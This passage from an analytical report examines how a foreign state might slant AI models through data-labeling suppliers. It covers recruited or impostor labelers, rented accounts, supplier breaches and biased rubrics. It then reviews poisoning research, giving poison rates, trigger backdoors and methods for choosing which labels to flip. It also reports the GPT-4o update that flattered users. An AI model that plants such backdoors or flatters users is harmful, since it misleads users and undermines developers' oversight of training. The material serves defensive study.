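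Control of a supplier can change quickly, as it did at Toloka. After the split, Toloka belonged to Nebius, an Amsterdam company formed from Yandex's international business. In 2025, Jeff Bezos's investment firm led a $72 million investment in Toloka, which had by then worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Pakistan Today's *Amazon’s Bezos leads new investment in AI data company Toloka*. Nebius gave up majority voting control in the deal but kept most of the economic stake. A developer that checked Toloka's owners in 2023 would have needed to check again in 2024 and 2025.

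Hovde judges a foreign supplier by whether it has more to gain from a reputation for good data than from obeying its government. Most commercial suppliers probably meet this standard, because customers can leave quickly. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huang and Wang 2026), a Chinese report on the industry, says that developers have begun testing what purchased data contributes to a model and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. A supplier that depends on the state for loans, premises or permission to operate has less reason to refuse the state's demands.

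### Payment and pressure on individual labelers

Falk and Brown argue that poorly paid labelers in countries such as Kenya, Uganda, the Philippines and Venezuela would be cheap to bribe. They also suggest that a foreign power might work through corrupt local officials instead of approaching the labelers itself. As evidence, they cite widespread corruption in those countries and Chinese and Russian interests in Africa and South America. These facts establish that an opportunity exists, but they provide little evidence about whether any government has wanted to use it.

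The argument also dates from 2023, and suppliers have since turned to better-paid professionals. These workers would cost more to bribe, and most live where a hostile government's police cannot reach them. The concern still applies to languages and subjects for which suppliers recruit in poorer or more repressive countries.

A government would first have to find the labelers. Suppliers do not publish labelers' names, but AlgorithmWatch reports that people who join Outlier must provide an address, a phone number, an identity document and tax details, and that they receive their pay through a service such as PayPal. A state might obtain some of this information from a payment company or from its own tax office.

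Recruiting labelers does not let a state choose which tasks they receive. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 people on a project are colluding, and that 300 of the project's tasks are comparisons about the island, each assigned to one labeler at random. The colluding labelers would receive about three of them. If the developer instead ordered those comparisons as a separate job for 100 people, including all 50 colluders, they would receive about 150. How the developer divides up its work can therefore matter more than how many people the state has recruited.

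The state could also lose its recruits at any time, since projects end and suppliers leave countries. Remotasks shut down in Kenya in March 2024, according to AlgorithmWatch. A government that had spent months cultivating Remotasks workers there would have had to start again.

Secrecy is harder to maintain here than on the other routes, because each recruit must know at least that somebody wants a certain kind of answer. If, for illustration, each recruit had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 39 percent with 50 recruits and 87 percent with 200. A government could lower the risk of exposure by punishing people who talk, but only if it can reach them.

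The nearest precedent concerns Wikipedia. Hershkovitz writes that editing networks linked to China's United Front Work Department, a Communist Party body that cultivates influence abroad, hired civilian freelancers to make subtle changes to articles. He cites a 2021 BBC report on Wikipedia's ban of several editors, which is limited evidence for such a specific claim. Wikipedia is also an easier target than data labeling, since anyone can choose an article and edit it.

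### State workers under false identities

North Korea has shown that a state can place large numbers of its own people in remote jobs abroad. The FBI's public notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 13, 2026) describes thousands of state-controlled workers who try to get hired by Western companies, often with stolen identities. The North Korean government receives an estimated 85 to 90 percent of their pay. The FBI assesses that North Korea is the only country that has devoted resources on a national scale to this kind of employment fraud.

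North Korean IT workers rely on paid helpers. Some keep an employer's laptop running in an American home while the North Korean controls it from elsewhere, and others appear on camera in job interviews or lend out their professional networking accounts. The FBI notes that teams now spread the laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that one police raid does less damage. Teams also hand entire jobs to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighboring countries. *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters*, Heiner's study for the Security Alliance, describes the same shift toward recruiting collaborators, some of whom don't know who they are helping.

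Many of these workers perform well. A Google executive told Axios about an employer who was told that an employee was probably North Korean and replied that he was "my best guy". Security officials told Axios that every Fortune 500 company they had encountered had unknowingly hired such a worker.

The documented aims of North Korea's IT workers are money and theft. In *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025), Okta, which sells identity-checking software, calls fundraising the main purpose and treats espionage and extortion as exceptions. The FBI gives theft more prominence because most of the workers must record their screens for their superiors, so they almost always take company data. Fortune cites an FBI estimate that the scheme brought in between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion over five years. There is no public evidence that any of these workers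 has altered training data.

North Korean IT workers could probably do labeling work. Labeling is remote, suppliers hire quickly, and expert projects pay well. Fortune reports that the workers already take freelance jobs and subcontracts, and Axios reports that some of them trained in AI at elite North Korean universities. The state also has a way to give them common instructions. *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, by the security company Flare, describes internal North Korean websites that track the workers' tasks, manage their devices and send out software updates.

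A state that wanted labeling accounts might be able to buy or rent them. In 2024 the United States charged a man in Kyiv, Oleksandr Didenko, with running a service that let remote IT workers buy or rent accounts on freelance job platforms in other people's names, according to The Star's *North Koreans posed as US tech workers to fund weapons, US says* (2024). AlgorithmWatch found a similar market for accounts with data suppliers, including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific.

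Differences in pay between countries drive that market. Outlier pays by local rates, so a worker in Kenya or India earns more on an account registered in Europe or North America. To find out how the trade works, an AlgorithmWatch reporter posed as a resident of Spain in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan number offered to open an Outlier account with the reporter's details. He used a residential proxy, a service that made his internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of his identity card. The man said he obtained ten such accounts a day.

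In a second test, AlgorithmWatch advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account in return for 40 percent of the earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One showed a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before, and mentioned that its owner gave him half the earnings. Another said he managed a team of labelers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

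The traders had reasons to exaggerate, and part of the market is fraud. When the reporter tried to buy an account, the seller took $100, demanded $50 more and never handed it over. But the trade survives partly because a real resident with a genuine document can pass every identity check and then let someone else do the work. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor and monitors behavior for signs of fraud. Judging by the 40 blocked accounts, this monitoring appears to catch at least some of the trade.

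AlgorithmWatch found no sign of a political motive, but a state could use rented accounts to choose which country its workers appeared to live in and which language they appeared to speak. One person with 40 accounts would need few accomplices, and a supplier that collected several opinions on the same answer might unknowingly get them all from that person.

North Korea also has a financial reason not to tamper with labels. A labeler whose answers look odd may lose the account, and the government would then lose the income. Tampering would make sense only if the government valued the effect on a model more than that income, and nothing published suggests that it does. Subcontracting would complicate this further, because someone would have to tell the freelancers in Pakistan or Nigeria to mislabel data, and they would then know about the tampering too.

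### Intrusion into a supplier's systems

An intruder who can edit a supplier's database could change the labelers' answers without recruiting any of them. Random assignment would not prevent this, because the intruder could find all 300 comparisons about the island with a text search, no matter who had judged them. The labelers would have done honest work, and few would see their answers again and have a chance to notice the change.

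The 2026 breach at Mercor shows that outsiders can break into a leading supplier's systems. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the breach to LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. A group called TeamPCP hid code in LiteLLM that collected login credentials. The code was found and removed within hours, but people download the library millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

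The extortion gang Lapsus$ then said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it posted appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP, despite Lapsus$'s claims. Nolan describes both as hacking groups and reports no link to a government.

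The published accounts describe stolen data but do not mention altered labels. Permission to read a database does not always include permission to change it, and whether the credentials stolen in March would have allowed edits is not public. Someone changing labels would also have to act after review ends and before the data is delivered to the developer, which keeps its own copy from then on. Backups and access logs could expose the change if anyone compared them.

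Stealing data can still make later tampering easier. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed developers' training methods, that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and that a resulting class action affects more than 40,000 people. *Explained* (2026), by the security firm Halborn, makes the plausible prediction that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could help an attacker poison it. A government with records of who works on which project would know whom to approach and which company's model they were training, information that labelers' anonymity and hidden customer names otherwise protect.

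Suppliers that monitor their workers can add to the data an intruder might find. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* describes a lawsuit alleging that Mercor monitors contractors' computers and shares the results with customers. Mercor disputes the claims in the suits against it. Such monitoring would make impostors easier to catch, but the records would be useful to anyone who wanted to identify or blackmail a labeler.

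### Influence over guidelines and reviewers

Labelers work from written guidelines, and on many projects other people review what they submit. Changing one sentence of the guidelines could affect every label on a subject. A dishonest reviewer would influence labels less directly. If a reviewer keeps rejecting answers that set out both countries' claims to a disputed island, labelers who want to be paid will soon stop writing them. They may believe they are only learning the customer's preferences.

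Slanting the labeling guidelines requires very few conspirators, perhaps a single project manager. But slanted guidelines are easier to discover than slanted individual labels, because the customer and every labeler can read them. On a project with 5,000 labelers, one complaint might be enough to reveal the slant. A biased reviewer leaves no such document, but sees only part of the work unless the supplier has very few people who can judge the subject.

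A rubric is easier to slant unnoticed because it applies to a single task, so fewer people read it. Rubrics can also be long. Huang and Wang report that experts hired by data suppliers break some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, and occasionally more than 100. A reviewer could easily fail to notice that one of 50 criteria had been left out. But if all 50 had equal weight, that criterion would have been worth only 2 percent of the score.

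Mistakes in grading material can survive review. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks for testing models. Huang and Wang report that 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks OpenAI examined had substantial faults. Nobody has suggested sabotage, but if so many faults can remain in a public test that specialists use constantly, a few deliberate ones could probably remain in a private rubric on an obscure border dispute.

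A slanted rubric could also reach several models. Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told Huang and Wang that suppliers design some datasets exclusively for one developer and deliver others to several. Hiding the customers' names would not protect a shared dataset from a state that wanted to influence chatbots in general, because the state would not need to know who had bought it.

Hershkovitz raises the possibility that intelligence services could place agents inside foreign laboratories or contractors, but gives no example of this at a data supplier. Open government influence over labeling is easier to document. Local governments in China help run labeling bases, and China has a national standard for labeling the data that trains generative AI. Companies that build chatbots for the Chinese market follow such rules knowingly. The rules could affect a foreign model if a supplier reused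 the guidelines, or data already labeled under them, for a customer abroad.

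## What tampered preference labels do to a model

Researchers have made a language model favor a chosen answer by tampering with 1 percent of its preference labels. In another experiment, 4 percent was not enough to change the finished model. Narrow aims need less tampering than broad ones, and attackers do much better when they can choose which labels to change. The developer's training method also matters. All of these experiments used open models that anyone can download. Most have 7 to 13 billion parameters and are now mainly of historical interest. The largest has 32 billion, and none is a current commercial model.

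### Flipped labels alone

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made a model write longer answers by flipping preference labels alone. They flipped 5 percent of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, then used the dataset to train LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. After the full RLHF procedure, the tampered model wrote a longer answer than an untampered one on 73 percent of test prompts. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86.

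The side effects were small. The reward model became about one percentage point worse at telling safer answers from more harmful ones, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 percent. The results depended on a careful choice of labels. Wang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the longer answer had lost, the difference in length was large, and a reward model trained on untampered labels gave the two answers similar safety scores. When they instead picked at random among all the pairs whose longer answer had lost, the model wrote longer answers on only 57 percent of prompts, and 13.7 percent of its answers were harmful. Labelers see only their own queues, so a colluding group would probably do worse than an attacker who could choose pairs this carefully.

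In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) achieved complete success by flipping 0.3 percent of labels, or about 90 in a dataset of 30,000 comparisons. But they defined success narrowly, as how often the poisoned reward model scored a single response above others. That response was the one a clean reward model scored lowest. The dataset contained many identical responses, so flipping a few labels on copies or near-copies of the target had a large effect. The figure also comes from one training run, because more runs would have cost too much.

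Wu and colleagues then tested the attack's effect on a finished language model, this time with a randomly chosen target response. The model chose that response less than 1 percent of the time with no labels flipped, 93 percent of the time with 1 percent flipped, and 99 percent of the time with 5 percent flipped. Outside language modeling, similar attacks usually needed more tampered data. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, they succeeded only just over 50 percent of the time, even with 10 percent of the labels flipped.

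*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attack that flips preference labels on only one subject. The attack is carried out by a dishonest platform, software that trains a model on a customer's preference data, but a data supplier could alter the data in the same way before delivering it. The software finds the comparisons about the chosen subject, in this case hate speech, and flips some or all of their labels. A quarter of the 6,192 comparisons were about hate speech. The mildest attack flipped a quarter of those, or about 6 percent of the dataset.

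That was enough to shift the scores that a clean reward model gave to the finished models' answers. But the experiment is weak evidence about modern chatbots. Its language models were versions of GPT-2 with 117 to 762 million parameters, and no people judged the answers. Entezami and Naseh attribute part of the largest model's shift to lower-quality answers. They also scored the finished models only on material related to hate speech, so it is unclear whether behavior on other subjects stayed the same. A state that wanted to avoid notice would need it to.

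### Triggers that unlock harmful answers

Some labelers write the prompts as well as judge the answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied what such a labeler could do by adding a secret trigger word to harmful requests and marking the more harmful answer as better. To simulate this, they altered a set of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons published by Anthropic, then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it.

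The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before any tampering, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in 73 percent of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 comparisons, lowered that figure to 42.5 percent for prompts with the trigger. It stayed near 74 percent for prompts without the trigger, so a developer who tested only those would not have noticed the problem.

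The chat model that learned from this reward model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the poison rate reached 5 percent, and it grew stronger at 10 percent. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. A rate of 3 percent was enough either when the reinforcement-learning stage ran twice over the data or when all the poisoned prompts concerned a single topic, murder. In the single-topic case, the backdoor worked well on murder prompts but spread little to other topics.

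Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning and that nobody checks the labels, both of which help the attacker. The average safety score on prompts without the trigger did not fall, but poisoning had a side effect that is visible in the published samples. At a poison rate of 10 percent, the models answered several of these prompts with only an ellipsis.

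### Praise for a chosen subject

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favorably or unfavorably. They had a language model rewrite good answers to mention the subject, then added comparisons in which these answers won. They used no trigger and did not flip existing labels. The additions came to 1 percent of one preference dataset and 4.6 percent of another. They also added the rewritten answers to the demonstrations for fine-tuning, so the results do not isolate the effect of the preference data.

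Baumgärtner and colleagues used Google's FLAN-T5 model with 11 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, FLAN-T5 generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the researchers trained FLAN-T5 on the selected answers. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more frequent and appeared in answers to at least 10 percent of test prompts. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded.

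Praise was easier to produce than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model mentioned the subject in at least 95 percent of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with it. In five of the attempts at criticism, it did so in 3 percent or less. The strongest successes would be useless to a government that wanted to stay hidden, because users would quickly notice a chatbot that praised Pfizer in every answer. A slanted account of the island that appeared only when someone asked about it would be harder to notice, but Baumgärtner and colleagues left that kind of targeting to later work.

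### Why the reward model is easier to corrupt

In RLHF, the language model learns only from the scores of answers it writes itself. If it never writes the slanted answer about the island, the high score the reward model would have given that answer has no effect.

Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack succeeded in every case where the fine-tuned model already mentioned the subject in the desired way in more than 5.3 percent of its answers. At a rate of 5.3 percent, a model has about an 82 percent chance (1 − (1 − 0.053)³²) of producing at least one such answer in 32 attempts. At 0.1 percent, the chance would be about 3 percent, and the reward model would rarely have anything to reward. Current training may give an attacker better odds. Barber and Denain's interviewees described 64 or 128 attempts per task, and with 128 attempts the chance would rise from 3 percent to about 12 percent.

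The corrupted reward model must also score the wrong answers higher consistently. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a reward model trained with a poison rate of 0.5 percent still scored the safer answer higher in 42.5 percent of pairs with the trigger, so it often rewarded safe behavior. The figure fell to 28 percent at a poison rate of 5 percent, the rate at which the backdoor reached the chat model. The penalty for drifting away from the original model also makes the attack harder. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may blunt malicious labels too, because it already has to tolerate disagreement among honest labelers.

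The poison rate that corrupts a reward model should not be quoted as the rate that corrupts a chatbot, because the two differed by a factor of ten in the trigger experiment.

### Attacks on direct preference optimization

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the trigger attack on the same Anthropic data, but trained with DPO instead of a reward model and PPO. They used Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for Llama 2 after five passes over the data.

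| Poison rate | Comparisons chosen at random | Comparisons chosen for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data is enough to corrupt DPO, compared with at least 4 percent for PPO. DPO seems to be only part of the explanation, because poisoning a random 0.5 percent of the comparisons did nothing, and the model became clearly more harmful only at around 4 percent. Reaching the lower figure required selecting which comparisons to poison, a method that had made little difference when Rando and Tramèr tried it on a reward model. The effect of selection also took time to appear. After two passes over the data, the selected 0.5 percent produced a rating of 2.09, compared with 1.99 for a random 0.5 percent.

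To choose which comparisons to tamper with, the attacker first trains a clean copy of the model on the whole dataset and looks for the comparisons where that copy most strongly favors the right answer. Ordinary labelers could not do this. Someone with access to a supplier's database might be able to, but they would also need to know which model the developer was training, because the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models.

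Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make models more harmful in general, without a trigger. They had to tamper with 25 percent of the data when they chose which comparisons to alter, and about 50 percent when they picked them at random. They call even 25 percent impractical, which suggests that a general shift is harder to cause than one tied to a trigger.

### Newer models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran one attack on 22 open models, including members of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They poisoned 3 percent of an Anthropic dataset by adding an ordinary question to the end of prompts as a trigger and rewriting the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They then trained each model with DPO and measured how much more often it mentioned the subject when the trigger was present.

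The average increase ranged from less than one percentage point, for Yi-1.5 with 9 billion parameters, to 82 points, for Qwen1.5 with 14 billion. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen2.5 family, the increase was 31 points for the 7-billion version, 78 for the 14-billion one and 54 for the 32-billion one. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters showed an increase of 18 points, compared with 43 for Llama 3 of the same size. The increase also varied by subject, with the same Llama 3.1 model mentioning Trump 47 points more often and immigration less than one point more often. An attacker could therefore learn little about a poison rate's effect on one model by testing it on another.

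Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rises linearly with it. For a subject that a model rarely mentions, the fitted line suggests that a little poison has little effect and that nearly all of the effect comes at higher rates, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little can change a model dramatically. In Llama 3, the line puts mentions of Tesla at 0.06 percent of answers with no poison, 0.07 percent at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, 0.25 percent at 1 percent and 4.5 percent at 3 percent.

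The attack sometimes made a model's answers less helpful. When Fu and colleagues made Qwen1.5 mention Trump, its answers to prompts with the trigger beat the dataset's own preferred answers 26 percent of the time, down from 58 percent. Cues that were not in the poisoned data can also set off a backdoor. In a separate test, the researchers trained models to be unhelpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and the models were also unhelpful when it gave 2026 or 2027.

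Wang and colleagues' attack, which makes a model's answers longer, has also worked on other models. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) repeated it using DPO on two Llama 2 models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Flipping 5 percent of labels made answers 25 to 163 percent longer on average, depending on the model and the dataset.

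These attacks ask for different kinds of access, and only some are open to a labeler who does nothing but rank answers.

| Aim | Poison rate that changed the finished model | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers (Wang and colleagues) | 5% | labels |
| One chosen response (Wu and colleagues) | 1% | labels |
| More hate speech (Entezami and Naseh) | about 6% | labels on that subject |
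| Harmful answers after a trigger, RLHF (Rando and Tramèr) | 5%, or 3% on one topic | prompts and labels |
| Harmful answers after a trigger, DPO (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 0.5% chosen, about 4% random | prompts and labels |
| Praise for a subject (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 1% to 4.6% | preferred answers and demonstrations |
| Mentions after a trigger (Fu and colleagues) | 3%, in some models | prompts and preferred answers |

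### The smallest number of flips

A careful choice of labels can save an attacker a lot of work, and theory helps explain why. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyzes a simplified form of DPO in which a fixed list of features describes each answer. In that setting, flipping a label changes the push on the model by the same amount at every stage of training, so an attacker can calculate in advance what each flip will contribute. In the example of the disputed island, the honest label pushed the two scores apart by 0.27 each, and the flipped label pushed them 0.73 the other way, a difference of 1. The two pushes would be different at another point in training, but they would still add up to 1 because they are the probabilities of the only two possible labels.

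Kusaka and colleagues ask how few flips would produce a given reward model. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let dᵢ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i, θᵢ the probability that labelers prefer the first answer, and w the weights. Training settles on the weights for which

Σ σ(w·dᵢ) dᵢ = Σ θᵢ dᵢ

The labels appear only in the sum on the right, so two sets of labels that give the same sum produce the same reward model. An attacker can therefore use whichever set requires flipping fewer labels.

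Suppose that the reward model has a single feature, which measures how far an answer favors one country's claim. In ten comparisons the two answers differ by 1 on this feature, and in an eleventh they differ by 5. An attacker could flip the label on the eleventh comparison instead of the labels on five of the others, because both change the total difference between preferred and rejected answers by the same amount.

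The main result is a lower bound on the number of flips. Let v be the part of the attacker's planned label changes that the features can register (mathematically, the projection of those changes onto the rows of the feature matrix). Then

flips needed ≥ Σ vᵢ² / max |vᵢ|

In the example, v has a size of 1/7 for each of the ten ordinary comparisons and 5/7 for the eleventh. The sum of squares and the largest entry are both 5/7, so the lower bound is one flip, which is the number the attacker needs. Kusaka and colleagues also derive an upper bound, which is never higher than the number of flips in the original plan.

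The assumptions favor the attacker, who sees the whole labeled dataset, knows the features and can set the share of labelers preferring each answer to any fraction. The analysis also assumes that the developer finds the best-fitting reward model exactly and that the features stay fixed during training, although they would change in most real systems. The savings are large only if there are many more comparisons than features.

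In tests on real language models, the method modestly reduced the number of flipped labels. When applied to the length attack with 5 percent of labels flipped, it removed 8 to 13 percent of the flips on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and 20 to 30 percent on one of about 161,000, though the attack also became weaker on the larger dataset. It removed none on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons. The theory shows how to carry out a given attack with fewer flipped labels, but it does not provide a minimum poison rate for language models in general.

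*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that attackers who add new comparisons, rather than flip existing labels, may need a large number of them to mislead RLHF.

### How far one labeler can move the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers labelers who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by doing this. The paper proves that existing methods for combining different labelers' views are not strategyproof, with an example that fits the island well.

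Suppose a balanced answer scores ½ for how well it presents country A's case and ½ for country B's, while a slanted answer scores ¾ for A's case and 0 for B's. One labeler cares only about A's case and the other only about B's. If both are honest, the balanced answer has a combined value of 1 and the slanted one ¾, so the model learns the balanced answer. If the first labeler also pretends to dislike any presentation of B's case, this cancels the other labeler's preference. The balanced answer's value falls to ½ while the slanted one's stays at ¾, so the model learns the slanted answer.

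The worst case is more extreme with more labelers, because a single dishonest labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for everyone by exaggerating her view of some quality that nobody cares much about. A strategyproof method, under which no labeler can gain by lying, has its own drawback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any such method can produce a model that gives as little as 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would give. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular labeler or always choose between the same two outcomes.

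One proposed compromise is to estimate each labeler's preferences separately and use the median. A labeler then gains little from lying if each labeler judges enough varied comparisons and the preferences have a simple linear form. Labelers can still control the median if more than half of them collude.

The worst case applies to methods that estimate a separate reward function for each labeler and weight them equally. Ordinary training pools the labels, so someone who supplies one label in a thousand has far less influence. The two-person example is more realistic for a subject or language that only two or three labelers can judge.

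### Evidence from deployed chatbots

Evidence from commercial models is less controlled. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that May that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI had released the update after its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

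The episode shows that a change in feedback can alter a model used by hundreds of millions of people and still pass the developer's tests, but not that a few dishonest labelers could do the same. The ratings came from ordinary users, who were presumably sincere, and OpenAI decided how much weight to give them. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown, and nothing in the episode corresponds to a poison rate.

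Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told the people training its chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The guidance became public through internal documents and interviews with current and former workers, some of whom thought the training favored right-wing views. xAI gave these instructions itself, with no outside attacker involved. They may have had a large effect on Grok or almost none, because nobody has published a comparison with a version trained without them, and Grok's political answers also depend on the standing instructions that xAI adds to each conversation.

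## What tampered demonstrations, rubrics and training tasks do to a model

A labeler who writes a demonstration has more control over a model than one who ranks two answers. A preference label carries at most one bit of information. A 300-word demonstration gives the model several hundred tokens to imitate, and it can contain a claim that the model would never have made. The labeler can also add a slanted answer to the training data directly, even if the model has not produced one.

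In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used tampered demonstrations, preference data or reinforcement-learning tasks to plant a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests. About 50 tampered demonstrations had as much effect as 200 tampered tasks, and tampered preference data had the least effect.

Sanderson and colleagues also needed few tampered demonstrations. They fine-tuned models on 4,500 refusals of harmful requests and 20,000 ordinary demonstrations. When they tampered with 90 of the refusals, which were 2 percent of the refusals and less than 0.4 percent of the dataset, the models obeyed more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none without it.

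### A number of examples or a share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Collecting more honest data may therefore protect a model less than the poison rates reported in most poisoning studies suggest.

Their largest experiments concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from bulk text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random tokens followed a trigger, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20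 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained open model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. We can't infer much about labelers from either result, because labelers do not write the web text used in pretraining.

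The fine-tuning experiments are closer to labelers' work. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that this hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The curve they fitted to the results is

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80 percent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how little they change.

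The researchers found the same pattern when they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The developer's settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the 1,000-example dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, to a sixteenth of its earlier value.

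Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less thoroughly than that of poisoning web pages. If their result holds for commercial models, a few dozen demonstrations from colluding labelers could plant a simple backdoor, no matter how many honest labelers the supplier hires.

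The result probably does not extend to a bias without a trigger, because honest demonstrations about the disputed island would counteract the slant. The number of colluding labelers needed would then depend on how much honest work about the island the developer has.

### Demonstrations followed by preference training

Later training can suppress a backdoor planted by demonstrations. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, 50 to 100 additional examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those examples taught the opposite behavior, answering in English when the question was in German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does could not write such examples on purpose.

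Ordinary preference training can also disable a backdoor by accident. Sanderson and colleagues further trained models that had a working backdoor on clean preference data, using either DPO or PPO. With both methods, the models almost completely stopped complying with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

The backdoor came back when the preference data contained the same trigger. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, tampering with up to 4 percent of the refusals had no effect after clean DPO. Tampering with 1.5 percent of the comparisons alone had a success rate of 92.8 percent, and tampering with 0.5 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the comparisons had a success rate of 100 percent. Sanderson and colleagues describe the last two attacks as having equal budgets of 1.5 percent, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If the preference set had about 42,500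 comparisons, like the version Rando and Tramèr used, the combined attack changed about 23 refusals and 425 comparisons, while the attack on comparisons alone changed nearly 640.

With PPO, tampering worked only when it affected both the demonstrations and the reward model. Even a reward model trained on data that was 5 percent poisoned had little effect unless the demonstrations had already taught the model to respond to the trigger. A round of clean DPO between the two stages largely prevented the backdoor from returning.

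A state would therefore gain from having people on both a demonstration project and a comparison project, all using the same trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the two stages different triggers, the effects did not reinforce each other. A developer may buy demonstrations from one supplier and comparisons from another. In that case, a group inside a single supplier might not be able to plant the same trigger in both, but a government that had recruited labelers at both suppliers could.

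### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies now sell, so it matters whether larger models are harder to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families that each included several sizes. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2 percent) were harmful.

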